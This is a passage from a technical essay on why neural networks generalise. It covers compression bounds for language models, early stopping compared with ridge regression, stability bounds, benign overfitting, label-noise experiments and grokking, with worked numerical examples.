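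Much of the disagreement is about which network the bound describes. Nagarajan and Kolter extend their negative result to PAC-Bayes bounds, but acknowledge that their linear classifier has a good bound once its noise weights are deleted. The tight bounds that Wilson cites likewise depend on a short description, which usually means a compressed network. One way to relate the compressed network to the original is to compare their predictions on fresh inputs, which need no labels, because their error rates can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. This makes the guarantee useful, but it requires held-out data, which a pure theory of training was supposed to avoid.

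Wilson has the better case that mathematics from before deep learning can certify that large networks generalise, but it is less clear that this mathematics explains why they do. A network with a short description is guaranteed to have a small generalisation gap, but the bound doesn't explain why training would find such a network, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks are more compressible. He argues that the optimiser plays little part, but he relies partly on guess-and-check experiments in which Peleg and Hein later found a flaw.

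### Bounds for language models

Language models are a demanding test of generalisation bounds because they have billions of parameters and a loss with no upper limit. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for models with about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, storing each parameter in 3 bits takes about 0.1 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. In the paper's worked example, the bound adds about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2. The total of 3.8 is well below the 10.8 nats of random guessing among 50,000 tokens.

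The bound also gets tighter for larger models, because their loss varies less from token to token and they lose less accuracy when stored in few bits. But it is still loose, since the gap observed in practice is extremely small when training uses each text only a few times. The bound applies only to a newly drawn next token after a context from the training data, and does not directly cover new documents. Finzi and colleagues report that bounds for whole documents require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

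*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtains a bound of 14.84 bits on the loss of GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing and 6.43 measured. Both bounds are non-vacuous, meaning that they are lower than the loss from guessing, but they are about twice the measured loss. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) adds that an earlier bound for LLaMA 2 covered a version with 2 bits per parameter and may not hold for the original.

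Much tighter bounds are possible when training changes only a small part of the system. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers choosing a prompt for a fixed model. The space of possible prompts is still large. With equal weight on every 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, the margin for 100 examples is about 1.05. If the weights came from a language model that gave the chosen prompt an average negative log-probability of 2 nats per token, the margin would fall to 0.46.

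Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the same principle to fine-tuning. They train a billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers, then train a second copy to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers. The pretrained model was fixed beforehand, so only the bits needed to describe the compressed change count towards the bound. If that change took 100 bits and there were 10,000 training problems, with many sampled answers to each, the margin would be about 0.06. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy of the compressed models. Those models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of models trained with an ordinary fine-tuning method. The guarantee holds only if the training problems are a fresh sample, independent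 of the pretrained model, so it fails if the same problems appeared in the pretraining text.

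## How training time and penalties limit what is fitted

The classical argument for stopping early relies on the assumption that training fits patterns that also hold in new data before it fits chance patterns in the training sample. For linear least squares, a simple formula gives the order of fitting, which depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. The formula also explains why stopping early resembles a penalty on large weights.

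### The speed of fitting in each direction

A direction is a weighted combination of the input features. We can always choose directions that are uncorrelated in the training set, and least squares then splits into a separate problem for each one. The strength λ of a direction is the average squared value of the training inputs along it.

Let w be the weight on one direction and ŵ the weight with the lowest training loss. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope with respect to w is λ(w − ŵ). Continuous gradient descent is the limit of very small steps, with time t equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. In this limit

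dw/dt = λ(ŵ − w)

and a weight that starts at zero follows

w(t) = ŵ(1 − exp(−λt))

By time t, training has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of whatever the data contain along that direction. Ordinary steps give nearly the same result. With λ = 1, fifty steps at a learning rate of 0.1 fit 99.5%, while the formula gives 99.3% for t = 5. A direction with a hundredth of the strength takes a hundred times as long to reach the same fraction.

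The fraction is the same for signal and noise, because the gradient does not distinguish them. If training has fitted a fraction g, the model misses 1 − g of the signal and has absorbed g of the noise. The noise has mean zero, so the cross-product averages out and the expected excess error along the direction is

signal × exp(−2λt) + noise × (1 − exp(−λt))²

"Signal" is the squared size of the true pattern along the direction, and "noise" is the expected squared size of the label noise along it. With n examples and a noise variance of s², the noise is s²/n in every direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) derive risk formulas of this kind in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. The version used here measures error on fresh labels for the training inputs.

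Suppose there are two directions, with strengths 1 and 0.01. The strong one has a signal of 1, and the weak one has a signal of 0.001. Both have a noise of 0.01, as they would with 100 examples and a noise variance of 1.

| Time t | Error, strong direction | Error, weak direction | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 | 1.001 |
| 5 | 0.0099 | 0.0009 | 0.0108 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0019 | 0.0119 |
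| 500 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0199 |

By t = 5, training has fitted 99% of the strong direction and 5% of the weak one. Almost all of what remains is noise, and fitting it nearly doubles the error. The best stopping time for a single direction is ln(1 + signal/noise)/λ, which is 4.6 for the strong direction and 9.5 for the weak one. The best compromise between the two is about 4.7.

The result reverses if the two signals are swapped, so that the strong direction has a signal of 0.001 and the weak one a signal of 1. At t = 5 the excess error is then 0.915, because training has hardly begun to fit the weak direction. Stopping at the best time, about t = 460, gives an excess error of 0.0199, compared with 0.0200 for training forever. Early stopping helps when the signal lies mostly in the strong directions. That isn't guaranteed, because a direction's strength depends only on the inputs, while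 its signal also depends on the labels.

Trained with squared loss, the ten-example classifier has one direction of strength 1.1, along which all ten examples follow their true class, and nine directions of strength 0.1, which describe differences between the examples. The model therefore learns the shared pattern eleven times as fast as the exceptions, and it reproduces the wrong tenth label only from t = 5.9 onwards. With the weaker shared feature of ±0.1, the strengths would be 0.11 and 0.1, so the model would learn the shared pattern only slightly faster than the exceptions.

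### Early stopping as a penalty

Ridge regression limits the weights directly. It adds α times their squared length to the average squared error and then minimises the sum. Along a direction of strength λ, it fits the fraction

λ / (λ + α)

A larger penalty α lowers this fraction, most in the weak directions. Stopping earlier has a similar effect, and setting α = 1/t makes the two methods roughly comparable.

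| Strength × time, λt | Fraction fitted by time t | Fraction fitted by ridge with α = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

In the ten-example classifier with squared loss, a penalty above 0.157 stops the model from reproducing the wrong label. That threshold corresponds to a training time of 6.4, close to the 5.9 at which gradient descent begins to reproduce the label.

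*Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) credits Friedman and Popescu with noticing in simulations that the two methods pass through similar series of models, and offers a theoretical explanation. Ali and colleagues then proved that, with α = 1/t, gradient descent always leaves a smaller fraction of a direction unfitted than ridge does, and the fraction it fits is at most 1.2985 times as large. Its signal term is therefore no larger than ridge's, and its noise term is at most 1.2985² = 1.69 times as large, so its total expected error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. This holds for any training inputs and any true weights.

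This guarantee covers errors in the weights and on the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove it only on average over true weights that favour no direction. In that case, with the best stopping time for gradient descent and the best penalty for ridge, the error of gradient descent is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.004.

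The guarantee limits how much worse early stopping can be than ridge, but not how much better. In the two-direction example, the penalty corresponding to t = 5 is 0.2, which gives an excess error of 0.036, more than three times the 0.0108 from early stopping. Even the best penalty, about 0.027, gives 0.0114. Ridge does worse here because the fraction it fits changes only gradually with a direction's strength. A penalty low enough to fit 99% of the strong direction, 0.01, also fits half of the weak one.

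Early stopping corresponds exactly to a penalty only if each direction has its own. Stopping at time t is equivalent to a penalty of

λ / (exp(λt) − 1)

on the squared weight of a direction with strength λ. At t = 5, this is 0.0068 for the strong direction and 0.195 for the weak one. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, prove that a correspondence of this kind holds for gradient descent with ordinary steps and any schedule of learning rates. They also show that early stopping brings no further benefit when the training loss already includes a large enough ridge penalty.

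Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, extend the comparison to new inputs without averaging over all directions of the true weights. They assume that the labels follow a linear function plus noise, that the signal is not too large relative to the noise, and that the inputs satisfy some technical conditions. For every such problem, gradient descent stopped at a suitable time has an excess error within a constant factor of ridge's, though the constant can be larger than 1.69. Ridge has no matching guarantee, because its error can shrink more slowly than gradient descent's as the data grow, even with the best penalty.

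The gap between ridge and gradient descent appears when the signal is concentrated in the strong directions. Suppose the strength of the i-th direction falls as i^(−a), and let r measure how concentrated the signal is. For r above 1, the worst-case error of ridge on n examples falls no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)), while that of gradient descent falls at least as fast as n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)). With a = 2 and r = 3, the exponents are −0.80 and −0.92. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand to a million examples would divide the error by about 250 for ridge and 590 for gradient descent.

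Early stopping is not the best method for every linear problem. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which a single pass of stochastic gradient descent has an error of order (log n)/n, while full gradient descent has an error of at least order n^(−0.2) no matter when it is stopped. In this example, the useful direction is weak, and there are a very large number of even weaker directions.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies classification with noisy labels and more parameters than examples. It proves that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. If training runs to convergence, the population loss grows without bound because the weights never stop growing. For a broad class of problems, the number of examples needed to reach a given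 error rate is polynomial in the size of the problem with early stopping, but exponential for any classifier that fits every training label. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

Gradient descent matches ridge less closely in classification. For any smooth convex loss, the weight vector from gradient descent is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the length of the one from the corresponding penalty, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. In logistic regression on separable data, the distance between the two vectors can tend to zero, but in the worst case it grows without limit.

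### A bound that grows with the number of steps

The least-squares formulas depend on the directions in the data. Hardt, Recht and Singer (*Train faster, generalize better*, 2015) looked for a guarantee that needs only the number and size of the steps. They used the idea of stability: if replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's loss on any input, the generalisation gap must be small.

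To measure this, they compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent on training sets that differ in one example. The runs start from the same weights and process the examples in the same order. A step on a shared example does not push the weights further apart, provided the loss is convex and the learning rate is small enough. A step on the differing example can add at most 2ηL to the distance, where η is the learning rate and L is the steepest possible slope of the loss. This happens in one step out of n on average. A distance between the weights changes the loss by at most L times as much, so after T steps

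expected generalisation gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

With L = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the bound grows by 0.2 per epoch, because an epoch takes n steps. It reaches 1 after five epochs, however large the training set is, and then gives no information about a loss between 0 and 1. Smaller learning rates delay this point.

A penalty on squared weights gives the loss a minimum curvature γ, so steps on shared examples bring the two runs' weights closer together. The bound becomes 2L²/(γn), which does not grow with training time. With L = 1, γ = 0.01 and n = 50,000 examples, it is 0.004.

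Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for these Hardt and colleagues need learning rates that fall at least as fast as c/t, where t is now the step number. If β is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, the gap is then at most of order

T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1)) / n

For 500,000 steps and 50,000 examples, this is about 0.014 with βc = 1 and 2.7 with βc = 9, ignoring constants. The learning rate would be c/500,000 by the last step, and few practical training runs reduce it that quickly.

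The bound is loose mainly because it has to hold for the worst possible training set and test input. Its derivation also uses the steepest possible slope at every step on the example that differs between the two training sets, even though the slope becomes small once the model fits an example well. The bound is also the same for real and random labels. The networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels in runs only a small constant factor longer than those with real labels, and their generalisation gap was about 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the number of steps and covers those runs must therefore allow a gap that large even when the labels are real.

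Even a tight bound would leave the best stopping point open, because a small generalisation gap does not imply a low population loss.

### The order of learning in neural networks

The least-squares formulas hold exactly for networks whose hidden units are fixed, so that only the output weights are trained. *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning* (Wang, Venkatesh and Judd, 1993) studied these networks and described three phases in the population loss. The loss first falls steadily, then reaches its minimum and begins to rise, and finally approaches from below the value it has at full convergence. If the labels contain noise, training reaches the best model before it reaches the minimum of the training loss.

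Wang and colleagues also defined an effective size for a partly trained network. For a learning rate η, this is

d(t) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ]²

where t counts steps. It rises from zero to the number of output weights, and the error from fitting noise is s²/n times d(t). In the continuous two-direction example, the effective size is 0.99 at t = 5 and 1.99 at t = 500, so stopping at t = 5 acts much like removing the second weight. The best stopping time grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. A hundred times as much data would cut the noise in the strong direction from 0.01 to 0.0001, and this would move its best stopping time from 4.6 to 9.2.

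These results assume that the network can represent the true function and has fewer output weights than there are examples. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, analyse a similar model without the second restriction. The strengths of its directions follow a power law, as they commonly do in images and text. If the strength falls as 1/i², the tenth direction is a hundredth as strong as the first. The model learned the strong directions first. With random noise in the updates, its test error fell to a minimum and then rose. Kramp and colleagues also find that the directions influence each other through the finite sample, which makes learning slower than when each direction is treated separately.

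Ordinary networks also change their hidden units, so their directions shift during training. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) tested the order in which such networks learn. When networks were trained on images with some random labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before they had fitted most of those labels, then fell as they fitted them. This supports the claim that networks learn simple patterns first. However, a simple pattern is not necessarily the right one. If water is easier to detect than boats, a network may learn to rely on the water first.

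Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculate how far apart learning and overfitting can be. Their networks have m hidden units and train both layers on noisy labels that depend on a single direction of the input. In the paper's units of time, training passes through three stages:

- At times of order 1, the network finds the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together.
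- Between 1 and m, the training error falls slowly while the test error stays roughly constant.
- From times of order m, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero and the test error rises.

In the last stage, the network also loses the direction it had found, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. Its test error approaches that of a method whose features do not depend on the data. In the calculation, the number of examples is proportional to the number of parameters. A network with ten times as many hidden units and ten times as much data would therefore find the pattern at about the same time but take about ten times as long to begin overfitting.

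The separation depends on small initial output weights. With large ones, the network can fit the noise without first learning useful features. The calculation replaces the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations. Montanari and Urbani report that this approximation describes simulated networks well, and they prove two simpler results that agree with it, but they have not proved the full result for real networks.

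Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, show a similar delay. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) attributes it to the dynamics of training and finds that the time before a model starts to reproduce its training images grows with the size of the training set. A training run long enough to make a model reproduce images from a small dataset can therefore be too short to do so with a large one.

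The ten-example classifier shows one reason for this. Each private weight gets its gradient from only one example, so its slope has a factor of 1/n, while the slope on the shared weight does not shrink as examples are added. The original classifier fits its wrong label after 34 steps. With 100 examples, ten of them mislabelled, and a private feature for each, fitting the wrong labels takes about 360 steps. With mini-batches of a fixed size, both would take roughly the same number of epochs. This is why the number of times a model sees each example often predicts memorisation better than the number of updates does.

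### Other ways to change which model training selects

Early stopping limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. Other methods change the loss, the data or the final prediction, and they do not all favour the same models.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. This is the same as adding a penalty on squared weights for plain gradient descent, but not for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Weight decay also acts on weights that the training data leave undetermined. If a feature is zero in every training example, early stopping leaves its weight at the starting value, but weight decay gradually shrinks it towards zero. If the boat and water features are identical in training, weight decay removes any initial difference between their weights. The model then relies on both equally, which makes repeated runs more consistent but does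 not identify the relevant feature.

Randomly dropping inputs of a linear model with squared loss has the same average effect as penalising each squared weight in proportion to the average squared value of its feature. Ridge shrinks the weights of weak features more than those of strong ones, but if the features are uncorrelated, dropout shrinks all the weights by the same proportion. When several features carry the same information, dropout spreads the weight among them, because any one of them may be dropped. Arpit and colleagues found in experiments with random labels that well-tuned dropout made noise harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real data. In the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues, dropout lowers the effective slope L, and weight decay lowers the effective β.

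Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirrored or cropped photographs, with the same labels. Unlike a penalty on weights, it adds information from its designer, who knows that a mirrored boat is still a boat. Copies with the boat on different backgrounds would train the model not to rely on water to recognise boats. Augmentation does harm when an alteration changes the correct label, as turning a 6 upside down does.

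Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. With two classes and a target of 0.95, the cross-entropy on an example is lowest at a score of 2.94, so the weights no longer grow without limit. The ten-example classifier would still reproduce its wrong label, but its shared weight would settle at 2.14 instead of rising past 9. On new examples it would give the predicted class a probability of 0.895, close to 0.9, the correct value when one label in ten is wrong. The match is this close partly because the amount of smoothing happens to suit that level of noise.

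Averaging the predictions of several models reduces the part of the error that differs between them. If each model's error has variance v and the errors of any two have correlation 0.5, the error of the average of five has variance 0.6v. Models trained on the same data share the effects of its noise, so adding more of them cannot reduce the variance below 0.5v. Averaging the weights from successive steps of one run takes less compute, and Hardt and colleagues prove that it halves their stability bound in the convex case.

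When a model sees each example only once, weight decay cannot help by limiting overfitting, which is the usual explanation for it. The loss on an example before the model's first update on it is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, so there is no generalisation gap to reduce. Large language models have often been trained in nearly this way. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) that weight decay helps in this case by improving the optimisation. Smaller weights make each update relatively larger, which acts like a higher learning rate and led to a lower final training loss in their experiments. Weight decay also prevented sudden jumps in the loss when training used a low-precision 16-bit number format.

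## When fitting every training label does no harm

The classical argument for stopping early also assumes that fitting the accidental details of a training set worsens predictions on new inputs. The ten-example classifier shows what this assumption depends on. Gradient descent moves the classifier's weights towards the maximum-margin solution, which has a weight of 8/11 on the shared feature and −19/11 on the private feature of the mislabelled tenth example.

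Fitting the wrong label does not reduce accuracy as long as the tenth private feature never occurs in a new input. If the feature occurs in one new input in ten, independently of the true class, and the two classes are equally common, the error rate is 5%, because half of the inputs with the feature are misclassified. An input of class −1 with the feature has a score of −27/11 and is still classified correctly, but an input of class +1 with the feature has a score of 8/11 − 19/11 = −1 and is misclassified. Stopping anywhere in the first 33 steps would have avoided all these errors, because until then the shared weight is still larger in size than the tenth private weight. The other nine private features cause no errors even if they recur, since a weight of size 3/11 cannot outweigh the shared weight of 8/11.

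The training loss is the same in both cases, but the harm depends on how often new inputs contain whatever the model used to fit the wrong label.

### Benign, tempered and harmful overfitting

Real inputs rarely have a feature unique to one example, but inputs with very many dimensions have something close to one. Suppose that labels with noise variance s² depend on one direction of strength 1, and that the inputs also vary along 10,000 irrelevant directions of strength 0.0001 each. The irrelevant parts of any two examples are almost uncorrelated, with a typical correlation of about 0.01, so each example has a combination of them that barely overlaps with any other example's. With 100 examples, the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly captures about 99% of the signal. The noise adds about 0.01s² to the error through the strong direction and another 0.01s² through the weak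 ones. The model therefore fits all the noise in its training labels with an excess error of only about 2% of the noise variance.

This is benign overfitting, which Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler analysed for linear regression in 2020. In plain words, they require few strong directions compared with the number of examples, and far more weak directions than examples. The weak directions must also have little total strength compared with the number of examples, or the fit would miss too much of the signal. A raw count of weak directions is not enough, because one of them could dominate. The relevant number is

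(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are the strengths of the weak directions. For 10,000 equal directions this is 10,000. If one direction had half of the total strength, it would be about 4, and fitting noise along that direction would affect most new inputs.

The noise does far more harm when the weak directions barely outnumber the examples, just as it does in least squares when the parameters barely outnumber the examples. Lavie and colleagues distinguish benign overfitting from tempered and catastrophic overfitting. In tempered overfitting, the predictions are roughly right everywhere but clearly worse because the model fitted the noise. In catastrophic overfitting, which occurs at the peak of double descent in model size, the predictions are wrong everywhere.

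A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is a simple case of tempered overfitting. If 10% of the training labels are wrong at random and the classes are well separated, it misclassifies about 10% of new inputs, however large the training set. Each wrong label affects only the predictions for inputs closest to that example. The ten-example classifier with a recurring private feature behaves the same way.

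### Random labels on photographs of cars

Neural networks learn their own features, so we cannot use the linear conditions to predict which kind of overfitting to expect from them. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested this on the task of telling cats from dogs, using 7,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Of these, 2,800 showed cats and 2,800 showed dogs, all correctly labelled. The other 1,400 showed automobiles, each with a random label of "cat" or "dog" that stayed fixed throughout training. The test set contained 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

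They tracked two errors during each run. The test error measured how well the network told new cats from new dogs, and the memorisation error was the share of training automobiles whose random labels it had not yet reproduced. They tested a convolutional network with fixed random features, which trained only its output weights, convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, and two residual networks, whose shortcut connections make greater depth practical. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per example. The networks with trainable features ran for 1,500 epochs on squared loss, without weight decay or data augmentation. The curves average about 30 runs.

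The fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks followed the classical pattern. Their test error fell, then rose as they fitted the random labels. The larger, deeper networks showed almost no such rise. They reached their lowest test error after they had matched the training label of every automobile, and further training barely changed it.

Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network could fit their random labels using features that never occur in the test set, like the tenth private feature in the harmless case above. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore ran a harder version of the experiment, with the random labels on 1,400 of the cats and dogs themselves, so that about half of those labels were wrong. At about 10 and 100 parameters per example, the deeper networks again had their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels, though some then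 got visibly worse.

The finding also held under a more typical training recipe, with cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and mirrored images, and a learning rate that rose briefly and then fell. Five architectures, each with about 2.7 million parameters, reached a steady test error while their training loss kept falling. Further runs with one of the residual networks used between 1,536 and 9,216 examples and up to 80% random labels. The final error was higher with more random labels, but it rose little late in training.

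If anything, the comparison favours early stopping, because it picks the best point on the test curve after the fact, and some of that point's advantage is luck. However, fitting the labels here means only predicting the right class. The squared loss was still above zero after 1,500 epochs, so the experiment does not show what happens at an exact fit.

### A solvable model of rules and facts

To find out when the best model can come at the very end of training, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used a mathematical model from Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. In this model, a fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random, and the learner is not told which are which. Farné and colleagues call the random labels facts, because some things that look random to a learner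 are worth remembering. For example, English verbs mostly form the past tense by rule, but "went" has to be memorised. The training data are the same as for ordinary label noise, but the learner is scored both on how well it applies the rule to new inputs and on how many of the facts it can recall.

A purely linear learner cannot do both well, since the rule gives no help with the facts. Kernel methods can. A kernel method compares a new input x with every training example and adds up the results:

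f(x) = a₁k(x₁, x) + a₂k(x₂, x) + … + aₙk(xₙ, x)

The kernel k is a fixed measure of similarity, and training adjusts only the coefficients aᵢ. When the inputs are random and have many dimensions, any two are nearly perpendicular. The similarity between different examples then depends only on the linear part of the kernel, whose size is μ₁². The nonlinear part adds μ⋆² to the similarity between each example and itself.

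The ten-example classifier has the same structure. Any two of its examples are similar through the shared feature, and each is also similar to itself through its private feature. A new input differs from every training example, so the μ⋆² part can fit random labels without directly affecting the new prediction.

It does affect them indirectly. Whatever the private part fits, the linear part does not have to. At an exact fit of all the training labels, the predictions on new inputs are the same as those of a linear model with a ridge penalty of

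b = μ⋆² / μ₁²

in the units of the model. The kernel therefore has a built-in penalty, even though its training loss is zero and nobody added a penalty to it.

The best value for this penalty is the ratio of the label variance that a linear function cannot explain to the variance that it can. In this model the ratio is

b_c = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

which is 0.94 with 10% random labels, 1.45 with 20% and 5.28 with 50%. Comparing b with b_c gives the phase diagram that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derive:

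| Built-in penalty | Error on new inputs during training | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| b below b_c | falls, then rises | before convergence |
| b equal to b_c | falls to the lowest value of any kernel in the family at any time | at the exact fit |
| b above b_c | falls throughout, but ends higher than with the best kernel | at the exact fit |

When b is below b_c, the linear part eventually fits too much noise. When b is above b_c, it avoids this but never learns the rule as well as it could. A run can therefore end with a poor model even when early stopping would not help.

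The boundary depends only on the share of random labels, and adding examples changes the size of the errors without moving it. For a kernel with b = 1.89, stopping early starts to help once more than 26% of the labels are random. The gain is small in the range that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot, with contours at 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. They also prove that when b is too low, an explicit penalty works better than early stopping. Adding exactly the missing amount gives the lowest error in the family, and no stopping time quite reaches that error.

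The result proves that the last premise of the classical argument can fail completely, but "best" here means only the best among kernels. Farné and colleagues compare the kernels with an ideal learner that knows how the data arise. With 10% random labels and two rule-following examples per input dimension, the best kernel trained on squared loss has an error of 20.8%, against 20.1% for the ideal learner. The relative gap widens with more data, because quadrupling the data eventually halves the kernel's error but divides the ideal learner's by four. With the hinge loss, which ignores examples once they are right by a sufficient margin, no kernel that recalls every fact generalises as well as the best kernel that forgets some.

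The theory also assumes that the rule has no preferred direction. In photographs, the useful pattern may lie mainly along the strongest directions, which could move the boundary. The most important limitation is that the kernels are fixed, while deep networks learn their own features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová state that their analysis does not explain how training gives a network the favourable balance. The trajectories of the best kernel and the deep networks look alike, which is a reason to investigate the connection but not evidence of a common cause.

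### When the error falls a second time

Even when fitting noise raises the test error for a while, stopping at the first rise can be a mistake. Nakkiran and colleagues trained residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. The test error of small networks fell throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, it fell and then rose, so they did best with early stopping. In large networks it fell, rose as they came close to fitting every label, and then fell again. In some runs with 10% label noise, the test error ended lower than its first minimum.

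This is double descent over training time. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by their conjecture that generalisation is at risk when a training procedure can barely fit its data. In a long run, a large network passes through this stage, whereas a medium-sized network is still in it when training ends.

The least-squares formula from the previous section can produce a similar curve for a different reason. Suppose there are 30 strong directions, each with strength 1, a signal of 0.01 and noise of 0.01. There is also one weak direction with strength 0.01, a signal of 0.3 and the same noise.

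| Time t | Error, strong directions | Error, weak direction | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 | 0.150 | 0.296 | 0.446 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.271 | 0.567 |
| 300 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.310 |

The model overfits in the strong directions before training has made much progress on the weak one. Stopping at the first minimum gives an error of 0.446, while a much longer run reaches 0.310. The noise in the strong directions remains, but the gain from the weak direction outweighs it. A temporary rise in error therefore does not by itself show that a network is passing through the zone Nakkiran and colleagues describe.

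### Grokking

A more extreme delay occurs when test accuracy stays near chance until long after training accuracy is perfect. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this delay in small networks at OpenAI and gave it its name. The standard example is addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing x + y by 97. A small transformer trains on a random half of the 9,409 pairs of numbers. It soon gets every training pair right but fails on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the held-out pairs climbs to nearly 100%. This takes longer when the training set is smaller.

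Training can keep changing the model during the plateau because the cross-entropy is still above zero, but this doesn't explain why the useful change comes so late.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted training and test loss against the overall size of the weights. They found that the training loss typically looks like an L and the test loss like a U, so large weights can fit the training set and still generalise badly. They used this finding to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

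According to *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), the prominent explanation now is that the network at first behaves like a linear model with fixed features and only later learns features suited to the task. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes another explanation, in which the patterns a network learns first dominate the training set but do not help on the test set.

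Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a model simple enough to calculate the delay. It resembles the ten-example classifier, but with a weak shared feature. Each input has one core feature, which equals the true class multiplied by a small number ε, and d nuisance features that are pure noise. The weight on the core feature is the product of two parameters, u and v, so its contribution to the score is

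θ = εuv

in favour of the true class. A value of 1 would fit the labels without any help from the nuisance features.

With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, the nuisance weights alone can classify nearly every training example correctly. The core contribution grows much more slowly, over a time proportional to 1/ε, and the nuisance weights shrink as it takes over. Test accuracy is only about 63% at θ = 0.5 and reaches 95% when θ is about 0.83. The delay occurs even without weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent the recovery by limiting the final value of θ. With weight decay set to 0.001, θ stays at zero when ε = 0.01 but still reaches about 0.9 when ε = 0.1. If there are more nuisance features than examples, the model can fit the labels exactly without the core feature, and its test accuracy can stay at chance.

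In this model, training fits the accidents before the shared pattern, so an early-stopped model would have learned the accidents and little else. The classical argument fails at an earlier step here because it assumes the opposite order.

Grokking can occur outside neural networks, as *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves for ridge regression. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found a similar delay in their kernel model when training started from large random coefficients, even though some of the labels were random and the features never changed. Late feature learning may well cause grokking in transformers, but grokking must also have other causes.

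Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, repeated the modular addition experiment but always put the two versions of a sum, x + y and y + x, on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. They kept the network, the optimiser and the number of training pairs the same, but held-out accuracy did not recover in any of ten runs with different splits. When they let more of the mirrored pairs fall on opposite sides, grokking gradually returned.

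They explain grokking as training that drifts, late on, into the region where parameter settings with a low training loss also have a low held-out loss. The two sets of parameter settings overlap only partly. This description is useful, but it can't be used to predict when the drift will succeed, because a partial overlap exists whenever a model overfits. A simpler reading of the experiment is that the symmetric split contains less information. A random half of the pairs includes at least one version of about 75% of the sums, while the symmetric split includes only 50%. Power and colleagues had already found that smaller training sets take longer, so a much longer run might still have succeeded.

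In the experiment, sudden spikes in the training loss, which earlier work had linked to grokking, also appeared in the runs that never recovered. Someone who sees perfect training accuracy and a flat held-out curve therefore has no reliable sign of whether waiting will help. Grokking shows that a run can still improve after its held-out curve goes flat, but that is a weak reason to keep every stalled run going.

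### Costs that accuracy does not measure

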